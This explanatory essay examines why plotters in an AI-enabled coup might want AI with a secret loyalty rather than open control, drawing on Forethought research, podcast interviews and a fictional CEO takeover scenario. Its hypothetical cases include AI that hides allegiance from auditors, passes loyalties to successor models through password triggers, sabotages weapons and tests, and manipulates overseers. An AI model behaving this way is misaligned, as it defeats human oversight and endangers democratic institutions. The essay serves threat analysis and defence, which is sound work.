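# Why someone seizing power would need a secretly loyal AI instead of open control

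## What open control and covert loyalty mean

In an AI-enabled coup, plotters illegitimately seize power over a state, using artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that would otherwise have required many people. The plotters may direct the AI openly, through an office or a form of access that others know they have. Or the AI may appear to serve an army, a government department or the public while really serving the plotters, which researchers call a secret loyalty. Someone who already controls a powerful AI can simply tell it what to do, so it isn't obvious why they would hide whom it serves.

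Part of the answer is that "control" covers very different situations. The head of an AI company controls the models used inside the company's offices but doesn't command an army that buys them. A president commands the army but did not build its software.

### Coups and the people they depend on

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites took power by force or the threat of force. In a military coup, members of the armed forces, usually senior officers, order units to seize important buildings, intimidate anyone likely to resist and announce a new government.

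In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and changes the law until no real check on their power remains. Davidson, discussing the report in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), offered Venezuela as the best case study, a country that was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say exactly when such a coup happens. Much of it takes place in public, and the head of state can claim at each step to be using the powers of the office.

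Davidson also thinks that the leaders of an AI company could attempt a coup. He admits this is more speculative, because the nearest precedents are rich American firms in much poorer countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup to suit its business.

Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and a workforce to keep the economy going. Any of them might refuse an order, report it or step in to stop it. A person, institution or AI system in a position to do this can be called a "blocker". The Forethought report warns that advanced AI could replace the human blockers. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

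### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions under which such AI would make a coup easier. Only one of them involves hiding an AI's allegiance.

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty when it obeys one leader or small group above the law and the institution it works for. This loyalty can be entirely open. In one of the report's scenarios, nobody is deceived about whom an army's robots obey. The army buys the AI-controlled robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

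An AI with a secret loyalty is more like a human spy, because it appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing somebody else's interests. Davidson and colleagues consider executives at leading AI companies the most likely culprits, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. In April 2025, they judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expected this to become much easier as AI took over AI development, because fewer humans would be watching.

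Exclusive access means that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. The model doesn't have to be loyal to them in particular, because their advantage comes from rivals not having anything as strong. This can happen because few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, or because executives within an organisation keep the strongest models for themselves, citing security. Someone with exclusive access could get better strategic advice than any opponent, or hack systems that nobody else could break into.

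The three can combine, as in the report's fictional example. The US government puts all advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves. The armed forces can't detect this loyalty and deploy drones and tanks built on those systems. Reeves eventually uses them to surround the White House.

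Reeves needs secretly loyal AI in the army, where he has no command. He does not need secret loyalty from the research systems, because he runs the project and they already obey him. His open control of those systems gives him the means to create covert loyalty in the army's AI.

A secretly loyal system could also give its master exclusive access to its best work by deliberately doing poorer work for everyone else. A head of state with a uniquely capable AI adviser might use its advice to win the political fight for openly loyal military systems, and so never need a hidden loyalty.

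### What makes a loyalty secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of secret loyalty. A model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, makes explicit that somebody must also have caused the loyalty on purpose.

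Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to do its weekly shopping and find the best value across all the shops in town. Someone has trained the assistant, without the family's knowledge, to advance the interests of one supermarket chain. The family is the apparent principal, the one the assistant seems to serve, and the chain is the hidden principal.

Such a loyalty can be crude or sophisticated, and Kwon and colleagues measure this along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates: at one end it waits for a narrow trigger that the attacker chose, and at the other the model continually judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action space breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions, from a single response fixed in advance to whatever it thinks would help the principal most. The shopping assistant could fall anywhere on this grid:

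| | The action is fixed in advance | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When the list includes oat milk, the assistant buys the chain's brand. | When a certain phrase appears in a message, the assistant does whatever would help the chain most. |
| **Broad activation** | On every order, the assistant moves the chain to the top of the results. | In every conversation, the assistant looks for chances to help the chain and decides how to use them. |

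Researchers disagree about how much of the grid counts as secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term for systems that work reliably and flexibly for their true controllers, which excludes models with a few abnormal responses to rare inputs. Kwon and colleagues include the narrow cases as well. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe a spectrum from simple backdoors to full secret loyalties, with narrow secret loyalties in between. They also built what they describe as the first model organisms of the narrow kind. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Theirs favoured a particular politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. They proved hard to catch in alignment audits, which examine a trained model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour.

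The bottom right of the grid is the most worrying part for a coup, because a plotter cannot list in advance every situation that will arise in a struggle for power. It also demands the most of the model. According to *AI Integrity* (June 2026), models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might acquire them in the near future.

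The cruder versions could still matter. Davidson argued on AXRP that a plotter might need only about a tenth of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided that the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. If it is enough for most of the force to do nothing, a system can help the plotter just by staying idle at the right moment, which takes little judgment.

### Four things that resemble a secret loyalty

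Suppose the supermarket chain offers its own shopping assistant and tells customers that it recommends the chain's products. This preference is stated openly, so it isn't a secret loyalty. The family may find it annoying, but they can discount the advice or use a different assistant. Kwon and colleagues make the same point about loyalties that a developer writes into a model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave. Public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation can perhaps deal with a bias that people know about, but they are much less effective against a hidden one.

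A helpful-only model is an AI model trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. As a shopping assistant, it would order vodka for a fourteen-year-old if asked. It has no hidden principal and works for whoever is typing. AI companies use such models internally for research and other purposes. For a plotter with access to one, this is a form of open control, and the important question is who else has access and who can see the requests.

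The oat milk case in the table is a fixed-trigger backdoor, in which the attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour during training. In a fully developed secret loyalty, as Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), the attacker supplies a goal, and the model works out how to pursue it. This requires much more of the model. The assistant would need some representation of what the chain is and what it wants, and it would have to judge whether a given conversation offers an opportunity and whether taking it would risk discovery. It might exaggerate a rival's delivery problems one day but give honest advice the next because the family is comparing receipts.

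Accidental misalignment is behaviour that departs from what an AI's users wanted, though nobody arranged it and no particular actor was meant to benefit. For example, the family's assistant might fill their cupboards with food they will never eat because its training happened to reward large orders.

A secret loyalty could also arise by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden motive from its content, and gives the example of a badly designed reward that leaves a model loyal to the company's chief executive. The essay treats this as less worrying than a deliberate loyalty, because an executive who never sought it is more likely to report it and have it corrected. That seems right, but an accidentally loyal model and a deliberately loyal one might behave identically. Investigators would need to know how a model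 became loyal before treating it as evidence of a plot, and tests of its behaviour alone may not reveal that.

### Authority and refusal

Plotters nearly always hide their plans, with or without AI, but hiding a plan is different from hiding an AI's allegiance. In another of the Forethought scenarios, a company has replaced all of its employees with AI systems and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. The plan depends on the government finding out too late, but it could work even if everyone knew whom the robots worked for.

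So a secret plot does not necessarily need a secretly loyal AI. Two questions help decide whether it does.

To control an AI openly, a plotter needs authority over it where it is used, and authority over the people who made it is not enough. A company executive can direct a model inside the company, but once an army is running that model, its orders come from the army's chain of command. A head of state has authority over the government's systems but not over the company that built them. Davidson does not usually picture secret loyalties in an executive coup, because a president can claim that it is proper for government systems to be loyal to the president. A foreign government has no recognised authority in either place, so it could not control the AI through open orders.

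The other question is who could stop the plan if it were visible. A president may have formal authority to instruct a military system, but officers might disconnect it, engineers might leak the instruction or a court might forbid it. The model might also refuse, if its developers have trained it not to assist with coups, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. If nobody could stop the plan, the plotter can give orders openly and has no need for a secretly loyal AI. Otherwise, the plotter has to persuade the people who could stop it, replace them or hide the plan from them, and a secretly loyal AI is only one way to hide it.

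## Plotters with no authority over the AI's users

A plotter has the strongest reason to want a secretly loyal AI when they make AI for another organisation. They are in much the same position as a company that builds an army's tanks but has no right to command them, because the army's officers decide where the tanks go.

A tank's manufacturer can't influence where the crew drives it. But an AI system that flies drones or advises generals makes decisions itself, and the company that trained it has shaped how it makes them. After a sale, that company can no longer give the system orders but may still have some influence over what it does. A plotter at the company would want to use that influence to make the system follow the plotter's orders.

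### Who gives the orders after delivery

Suppose a company sells a defence ministry the AI that flies its drones. Before delivery, the chief executive can instruct the model directly or tell staff to retrain it. Once the ministry has the system, it decides who can log in, which network the system runs on and who may give it orders. If the chief executive rang an air base and asked for twenty drones over the parliament building, the duty officer would refuse and probably report the call.

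Davidson described the same barrier on AXRP, although he was talking about a president's opponents. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the opponents might put their own AI into an army of robots loyal to the president. Davidson doubted it, because the government controls the machines and nobody else can run software on them. Other people's AI could analyse the situation and make recommendations, but it would have no legal authority to act. A supplier who wanted to command the army would face the same problem.

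The supplier keeps some open leverage. Depending on the contract, it might host the model, control updates or restrict how the customer uses it, and suppliers and governments have already argued in public about such terms. But this leverage mostly lets the supplier withhold service. A chief executive who shuts down the ministry's drones disarms the ministry but doesn't gain any drones. That helps only a plotter who has troops from somewhere else.

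A drone company could offer a defence ministry drones that openly put the company's chief executive's orders above the ministry's. The ministry would surely refuse, because it would be paying for weapons that someone else controlled. If it learned of the arrangement only after delivery, it would ground the drones. It couldn't compensate for weapons that might be turned against it the way a family can discount a shopping assistant's known bias.

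One exception is that a small country that relies on a foreign ally for its defence might knowingly accept systems that the ally controls. The ally would then have open control and wouldn't need a secretly loyal AI.

More than 60 per cent of US federal employees already use AI daily, according to *AI Integrity*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes advanced models that serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting. Most of this work is presumably advice and paperwork for people who make the final decisions. A hidden loyalty in such a system could slant an analyst's report, but the system couldn't surround a parliament as soldiers can. The argument about suppliers therefore matters most if AI replaces soldiers.

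### Where Project Prometheus needs a secret

In a scenario by Davidson and colleagues, the US government launches Project Prometheus in 2030 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to use it for national security. The fictional Nathan Reeves, who uses robots to surround the White House, runs the project and can give his orders openly inside it.

When the work is nearly finished, Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and he can't give them orders. His AI adviser then suggests the secret loyalty. Reeves is about to hand the systems to people who don't work for him, and he wants the systems to keep obeying him, so for the first time he needs to hide whom an AI serves.

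Reeves has to hide the drones' loyalty more because of his job than because of the technology. If he had announced that the new drones would follow his orders over those of the generals, the Pentagon would not have deployed them. A president with the same ambitions could argue in public that the army's robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and he might win.

Reeves also needs the secret only until he has enough force in place. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders the robots to move, and military leaders discover that they can't countermand him. Everyone then knows whom the robots serve, but it's too late to matter. He has to hide their loyalty from before the Pentagon takes delivery until that point, which could take years, with some risk of exposure throughout.

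The scenario makes this easy for him because Prometheus has overtaken everyone who might check its work, so no outside organisation can detect the loyalty. If the government had kept two or three strong AI developers in business, the Pentagon could have asked one of them to examine the drones, or bought some of its drones elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

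### Loyalties passed to later models

Reeves's systems pass their loyalty on to each new generation, and a real plotter would probably need something similar. A model a company trains this year is unlikely to be the one that controls an army later. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* therefore treats passing the loyalty on as almost always necessary for an attacker aiming at a future in which AI holds substantial power.

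A secretly loyal model could contribute to a coup without ever leaving the company. If AI systems do much of the work of building the next model, a loyal system could make its successor loyal too, and each successor could do the same until an army uses one of these models. Davidson and colleagues expect the first step to be the hardest, because other AI systems might notice and oppose it. Once there are loyal systems throughout the development process, they would help with later steps, although any humans still overseeing the work could catch them.

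Plotters could also reach the army through other companies. Davidson and colleagues point out that defence contractors may have to use the leading project's AI to stay competitive, and that this AI could then compromise the weapons it helps to design. An army might inspect a system carefully when buying it and still be years too late, because the loyalty began in a model the army never saw.

The internal model's loyalty doesn't always have to be secret, since Reeves's research systems obey him openly. But if human researchers still use the same model and check its work, it has to appear to serve them.

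AI companies have already delegated much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures the companies published. Anthropic estimated that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

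Pistillo and colleagues worry about accidental misalignment. They describe a "misalignment cycle", in which flawed AI agents build successors with the same flaws and sabotage the tests that might reveal them. Nobody in their account plants a loyalty, so their figures aren't evidence that anyone has tried. But a planted loyalty could spread the same way, and the lack of human review would help it just as much. Humans still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI agents will be developing their own successors without human involvement.

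A plotter's need to reach later models also helps defenders. A loyal model could favour its principal in many small ways that nobody would think to check. But to influence its successors, it has to interfere with the data, code or decisions used to train them, and a company can restrict access to those and monitor them. Joe Kwon makes this argument in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, and adds that this defence works only if the company can trust its monitors, which may already share the loyalty if they are AI models too.

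### Four kinds of outsider

The people who might want a secret loyalty have very different amounts of open authority to begin with.

| Plotter | Can order openly | Cannot order openly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive at an AI company | The company's staff and internal models | Customers' systems after delivery |
| Ordinary employee of the company | The AI systems that come with the job, for approved work | The company's training decisions or its customers' systems |
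| Foreign state | Its own AI systems and armed forces | The company or its customers |
| Official outside the military chain of command | Their own department's systems | The army's systems |

An AI company executive is the best placed of these plotters. As Davidson noted on AXRP, an AI company has exclusive access to its best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Colleagues may object to an executive's orders, but they recognise the executive's right to give them. The executive has no such authority over customers, so the hard part is giving the AI a loyalty that customers can't detect.

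An ordinary employee has to deceive the employer as well as the customer. Davidson thought the employees best placed to try were those who give a model its personality and goals, and that they would have an even better chance if they colluded with the people who test models for hidden goals. This seems a good reason for a company to keep the two groups independent.

A foreign state has plenty of resources but no authority anywhere between the laboratory and the army. Davidson and colleagues think it likely that major rival powers will have a few insiders in each other's top AI projects, supported by large hacking and research programmes. Those insiders could never reveal whom they work for, so a foreign state needs secrecy from the start, whereas a chief executive might not need it until the product is released.

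Officials are the hardest plotters to classify, because their authority depends on their office. A finance minister has no more command over military drones than a software engineer does. But if the government takes over AI development, the official in charge of it acquires most of an executive's powers, as Reeves does. An official might also help buy the army's AI. Filan raised the possibility that admirals would make the robots under them personally loyal, and Davidson thought that people involved in procurement and software setup were better placed to do this than commanders. A procurement official can set requirements openly, but could hardly write into the contract that the robots must obey the procurement office.

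A secret loyalty would also be more useful to a plotter who already has power. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a secretly loyal AI has an ally whose money, office and contacts it can use. If such an AI inside a ministry recommended a larger contract with its maker, the maker's chief executive could accept and supply more loyal systems, while a junior engineer could do very little with the same help. This is another reason to worry more about executives, even though engineers have less open authority and so depend more on secrecy.

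### Private AI and hacking as substitutes

A plotter might use a powerful AI in private instead of a secretly loyal one. A helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse requests, could draft a plan for a coup, look for legal loopholes and suggest which officials to approach. But it would run on the plotter's computers and have no command over the army's drones.

Filan asked whether exclusive access to AI would be enough for a coup on its own. Davidson thought this was "a lot less clear" than the route through loyal military systems. He suggested that the obvious use of a superior AI adviser would be to ask it how to get loyal systems into important institutions.

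The plotter could instead have the AI build a new army. Davidson imagined automated factories, perhaps disguised as a military research project, that quickly produced weapons good enough to defeat the official forces. The plotter would command these weapons openly, so nobody would need to plant a secret loyalty. This plan depends on much stronger claims about what superintelligent AI could do with little physical infrastructure, and Davidson was unsure about them.

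Hacking doesn't require prior loyalty either, and the hacker need not have helped make the AI. Davidson and colleagues think that a group far better at hacking than everyone else might take over many military systems at once, disabling some and using the others. If AI from a single project had designed most of those systems in a hurry, many might share the same weaknesses.

In one scenario, a president who already commands the army is opposed by the legislature, so he hacks the military's robots and uses them to impose martial law. The scenario doesn't explain why he can't simply give the order, but the robots may have been designed to refuse illegal ones. Hacking would then let him bypass both that refusal and any officers who objected. In another scenario, a group of officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on. It tells everyone that the coup already has broad support,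 and nobody puts up serious opposition.

An outsider could also take command of someone else's AI by hacking it, without a secret loyalty. The better method depends partly on the plotter's skills and access. A hacker has to find weaknesses that the defenders haven't repaired and exploit enough of them on the right day. A secret loyalty is built into the AI in advance and can stay dormant until it is needed, but the plotter needs access to the people or systems that make the AI. A foreign intelligence service with excellent hackers and no insiders might therefore prefer to break in, while the chief executive of the company that makes the AI already has the access needed to plant a secret loyalty.

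The case for a secret loyalty seems strongest when the plotter has a large enough lead in AI to fool the customer's inspectors but not enough to overpower the customer. If the plotter's AI were so far ahead that nobody else could inspect it properly, the plotter might also be able to hack the army or build a better one, and so might not need a secret loyalty.

### What a password would change

Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026), a rough research note, distinguishes three kinds of planted behaviour. A model with an always-active loyalty pursues its hidden goal all the time. A model with a password-triggered loyalty starts pursuing its hidden goal only when it encounters a particular password. In the third kind, a password unlocks helpful-only behaviour, so the model drops its safeguards and follows whatever instructions come next.

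For the company that sold drones to the ministry, the kinds of secret loyalty differ mainly in how much contact the plotter needs with the AI. If the ministry runs the drones on a network that the company can't reach, an always-active loyalty could still work, because the model itself looks for the right moment to act. That requires a very capable model, and any test might reveal the loyalty because it is always active.

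A password-triggered loyalty is harder for inspectors to detect, because the model behaves normally until it receives the password. But the plotter needs a way to get the password into the ministry's network, perhaps through an accomplice. Once triggered, the model could still work out for itself how to help the plotter.

A model with password-unlocked helpful-only behaviour is loyal to no one and obeys anyone who has the password, including a thief. The plotter must also supply the plan, because the model only follows instructions. Its advantage over an ordinary helpful-only model is that the plotter can use the password on copies that belong to somebody else. Davidson notes that the password might even work on the AI systems that are supposed to report an attack.

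He considers this last kind much less worrying than either form of loyalty, though possibly much harder to defend against. In his example, an insider uses the unlocked model to make later models secretly loyal, which then seize power. Forethought's note treats all three as potentially catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research and development.

Even if the loyalty is always active, the plotter may eventually have to contact the model. People's interests change, and a model that hasn't heard from the plotter for years may be working towards something the plotter no longer wants. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the model will probably need to communicate with the plotter and check that the messages are genuine. Investigators can exploit this by impersonating the plotter and seeing how the model responds.

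The same essay describes a more limited loyalty, in which the model works harder or ignores its usual restrictions when a request appears to come from the principal. This might suit the chief executive better than a model that always looks for ways to help. The ministry's drones could obey the ministry for years, and would need to obey the chief executive only on the day of the coup.

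## Plotters in command who face people able to object

Unlike the company that sells the army's robots, a president who wants them to obey him already commands the army. But he has to worry about people who could see what he is doing and stop him. He could hide the robots' loyalty from them, or announce it and argue that it is right.

### The case against hiding anything

Davidson argued on AXRP that a president who acts openly has an advantage over a company that has to hide. The president claims a legitimate reason for each step and defeats his opponents as he goes, so there is no secret to discover.

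A company that plants a secret loyalty in an AI has to worry about discovery for years. In Davidson's example, someone invents a better test five years later, runs it on a stored copy of the model and finds the loyalty. The company's own employees might also run tests it didn't expect, or go through old records of the training data. Davidson thought a company considering the idea might keep concluding, until quite late in AI development, that it would probably get caught.

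Davidson also thought open loyalty alone could be enough for a coup. In his story, tension between the United States and China is rising, and the US is rushing AI into its armed forces. The president says military AI should of course obey the commander-in-chief, since nobody ever expected a drone to check whether its orders were legal. Critics point out that he could use such an army to stage a coup. But he has plenty of supporters and a reputation for punishing people who cross him, so he gets his way. He doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. He then ignores one limit on his power after another, and when protesters fill the streets, he orders military robots to disperse them.

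A president seizing power doesn't need a very good legal argument. Filan mentioned the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US president personally controls the whole executive branch. Davidson replied that the Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but it makes no provision for a robot army, and he couldn't be confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one. Filan observed that the people resisting such a president might at some point look like the ones staging a coup.

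Acting openly has risks too, because opponents know what they are fighting and have time to organise. Davidson gave the example of Venezuela, where opponents jailed the head of state for a while before he returned to power. He saw arguments on both sides about whether a president or a company was more likely to plot a coup. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He thought a couple of the necessary steps, such as an executive deciding to do something so extreme and the plan then working, might each be about 40 per cent likely. He also wondered whether 10 per cent was too low, because a coup could come from either a company or a president.

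### When nobody says which order comes first

An open loyalty is easier to defend if its limits are vague. In a scenario by Davidson and colleagues, army robots must follow both the law and the head of state. The generals and the head of state can both be honest when they tell a legislature that the robots obey the law and he tells his supporters that they obey him, because nobody learns which the robots put first until he gives an illegal order.

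The same report includes a government scenario in which even the AI's loyalty to one person is public. A popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks that those directives are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but he replaces the staff with loyal AI, and the courts allow it under pressure from him. Many of the people who object could in principle have stopped the plan, but the president succeeds without hiding whom the AI serves.

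Better drafting would help, but Davidson and colleagues explain why it may be hard. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an AI that questioned every instruction would be useless. Somebody has to decide how much legal risk the AI should accept, and what it should do if a court and a president disagree about the law. The AI might also lack the information to judge an instruction. Current military systems avoid the problem by following instructions, with a human operator responsible for keeping within the law. Generals may be reluctant to hand that responsibility to a machine, particularly in a crisis.

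All of this can happen without a plot. A head of state might want obedient AI because it makes governing easier, and only later realise that it would also support a coup. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be able to succeed. An army that leaves the robots' priorities unclear could create that opportunity by accident.

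### Who could stop an open plan

A president who says openly that the robots obey him is still unlikely to reveal that he plans to use them against the legislature. He is hiding his purpose, not the robots' loyalty. Hiding the purpose is often enough, depending on who could object and what they would see.

**Courts and legislatures** could object only if they saw the rule that sets whom the robots obey, or an order given under it. A court could strike the rule down if someone brought a case, and a legislature could refuse funding or write a different rule. If the president's lawyers can make the rule sound like ordinary military command, he only has to hide his purpose. He needs the robots to be secretly loyal if judges or legislators would reject his personal control of them however he described it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share information about their models with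 legislators from every major party, so that a president's allies aren't the only ones who see it.

**Procurement officials** see the contract, the technical requirements and the test results before any robots arrive. They can refuse to sign, or insist that several officers approve any large operation. They can also buy from more than one company. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI could steer a robot while another's could shut it down. Officials would probably accept a requirement that robots follow the lawful orders of the commander-in-chief, so a president would again need to hide only his purpose. Contracts also offer some protection against a president who changes his mind, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone.

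Boards of AI companies mostly see what executives and auditors show them. A board can dismiss the chief executive, order an independent audit or limit who may use the strongest models, but Davidson thought few checks on these chief executives were effective in practice. An executive who wanted an unmonitored model could tell the board that monitoring slowed him down or created legal liability. The board might well agree without knowing what he wanted the model for. He would need to hide a model's loyalty to him only if the board had independent experts examine that model.

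**Co-workers** are harder to fool, because they see the work. An engineer told to make a model favour the chief executive knows roughly why, whatever the chief executive says. The engineer can refuse, tell a colleague or go to a journalist. Davidson thought a company would certainly fail if it told its staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet. Hiding the loyalty in the finished model doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to put it there. The plotter needs a few willing accomplices, or AI that can do the engineers' work.

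**Users** see only the AI's answers. They can complain, stop using the AI or compare its answers with another system's, though they may not have any to compare. A plotter who wants to influence users needs to hide the AI's loyalty more often than one who wants to command robots. A robot can block the door of a legislature whether or not legislators trust it, but legislators who knew that their AI adviser worked for the president would ignore its advice on how to oppose him.

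### Lying about the reason

A plotter who is entitled to command the AI can also give a false reason for an order. The AI then has no hidden allegiance, but the plotter has deceived either it or the people who might object.

Davidson and colleagues expect that military leaders could use AI to write careful justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. For example, a president could order the army's robots to surround the parliament and tell them that terrorists have taken hostages inside. Robots that would refuse to help with a coup might follow the order because it appears to be part of a rescue.

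He could deceive the public in the same way. In another of the report's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure, and the public blames a foreign power. He uses this as an excuse to invoke emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

Many plotters will find it more attractive to give an AI a false reason for its orders than to make it secretly loyal. They don't need access to the AI's training to lie to it, and the lie may only have to last a few hours. But if they claim that there are hostages, for example, somebody might check. A deceived AI also has no reason to protect the person who deceived it. If an investigator asks what orders it received, it will probably answer truthfully, whereas a secretly loyal AI might not.

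Defenders can prepare for this without knowing which lie a plotter will choose. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and perhaps allowing a court to veto them. More tentatively, they suggest a fixed rule against these weapons firing on citizens inside their own country, whatever the weapons had been told about terrorists.

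Davidson proposed on AXRP that an AI facing a legal dispute could predict how the Supreme Court would decide it if the judges acted in good faith. He added the good-faith condition because judges who had joined the plot could otherwise get the AI to treat a coup as legal.

### A chief executive's quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is the most detailed story of a plotter who starts in command. Kastner wrote it with the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a large lead over its rivals and increasingly capable AI systems, numbered Agent-3 to Agent-5. Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but that testers can't reliably tell what its goals are. He admits these assumptions are in some tension.

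He also assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power. The team's guesses range from 2 to 20 per cent for the chance that some chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself doesn't take over.

By July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has a private version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. Some of the steps that follow do not depend on a secret loyalty.

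| What happens | Would it work without a secret loyalty? |
|---|---|
| **July 2027:** The chief executive plans with his private Agent-3, because he doesn't dare ask his engineers. | Yes. The AI obeys him openly, and nobody else is listening. |
| **August 2027:** He claims to be investigating insider threats, and a few submissive employees give him extra access. His AI then makes the company's next models secretly loyal to him. | The lie would work. This step creates the secret loyalty. |
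| **Later in 2027:** The president puts an oversight committee in charge. The chief executive gets one seat and loses his special access. | No. His orders would no longer be enough. |
| **Early 2028:** The committee and Agent-5 persuade the government to close rival American projects and give OpenBrain their computers. | Perhaps, but the committee would control the result. |
| **Late 2028:** Agent-5 helps to design weapons for the Pentagon and leaves hidden weaknesses in them. | No. An honest AI would not do this for him. |
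| **Late 2028:** Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes him on social media and quietly sabotages his rivals. | The speeches would. The rivals would stop using an AI that they knew was his. |
| **After the 2028 election:** A friendly president makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. | Yes, if he could get that far. |

Before the committee arrives, the chief executive can use his position to get almost anything he wants, and he needs to hide only his purpose. If he had relied on open control alone, he would have lost it when the committee arrived and his special access ended. A secretly loyal AI protects him because it would still obey him after he lost his authority. A president approaching the end of a final term might want one for the same reason, even if every robot in the army already obeyed the president's office.

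The committee also shows why the loyalty has to be secret, since its members use the AI too. When some of them consider seizing more power for themselves, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it. They would be unlikely to take this advice from an AI they knew was working for the chief executive.

Kastner describes other versions that need less secrecy. If a personality cult had formed inside OpenBrain and the likely whistleblowers had lost their influence, the chief executive could change the models fairly openly. Or he could shape the model spec so that it implicitly resolved conflicts in his favour. Employees who noticed might be loyal to him or feel unable to intervene.

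A commenter on the AI Futures Project site asked for a version in which the company's leaders know about the AI's loyalty, and pointed out that companies didn't have to publish a model spec or even have one. Even then, the loyalty would be secret from customers and the government. A committee that insisted on reading the full spec would probably put an end to it, unless most of the members were friends of the chief executive.

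### Whether it would succeed

Kastner's story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where several readers argued about whether the secret loyalty would achieve as much as he supposed. One reader thought that slightly biased media and slight sabotage of rivals would multiply the odds of a takeover by ten at most, and that the odds without a secret loyalty were so small that even this wouldn't make success likely.

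The reader's main reason was that many powerful people already compete for control, so a large shift in power takes forceful action, which the losers would notice. The reader compared Agent-5 to TikTok, which could have adjusted what its users saw but probably could never have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party into power. An AI trying to do more would have to behave "somewhat blatantly" and then organise a huge cover-up.

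A commenter named Daniel replied that Agent-5 is a collective of millions of copies. He thought it would need only the political skill of the best humans, just as a million robots could beat an army if each fought as well as an expert. Kastner tentatively agreed, adding that Agent-5 would know what everyone involved wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way, and that the chief executive already had power and prestige.

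The sceptical reader partly conceded after learning that the AI in the original forecast was meant to be "wildly superhuman" at politics. The reader thought such an AI would more likely than not succeed at the manipulation in the story. Another objection was that nobody had described how an AI would get from nudging large groups to persuading specific people to do specific things. This objection seems serious because Kastner's story depends on a president signing orders and appointing the right adviser.

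If the sceptical reader's factor of ten is roughly right, a secret loyalty adds most to the danger from people who are already close to power. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 10 per cent chance of taking over to about 53 per cent, but raises a 0.1 per cent chance to only about 1 per cent. This counts against one reply, which suggested that if a chief executive had a 10 per cent chance of taking over without a secret loyalty, the loyalty was a distraction from the real danger.

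### Fewer colleagues but the same outsiders

OpenBrain's chief executive can keep his plan from the engineers because AI already does most of their work. Real companies are also handing more of this work to AI. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, cited Anthropic's amended stock market filing as saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

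Engineers are still involved, since AI led only 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, by the estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite. But an engineer responsible for 45 times as much code can't know it as well as code they wrote themselves, and someone who would have noticed a strange change in 2024 might miss it now.

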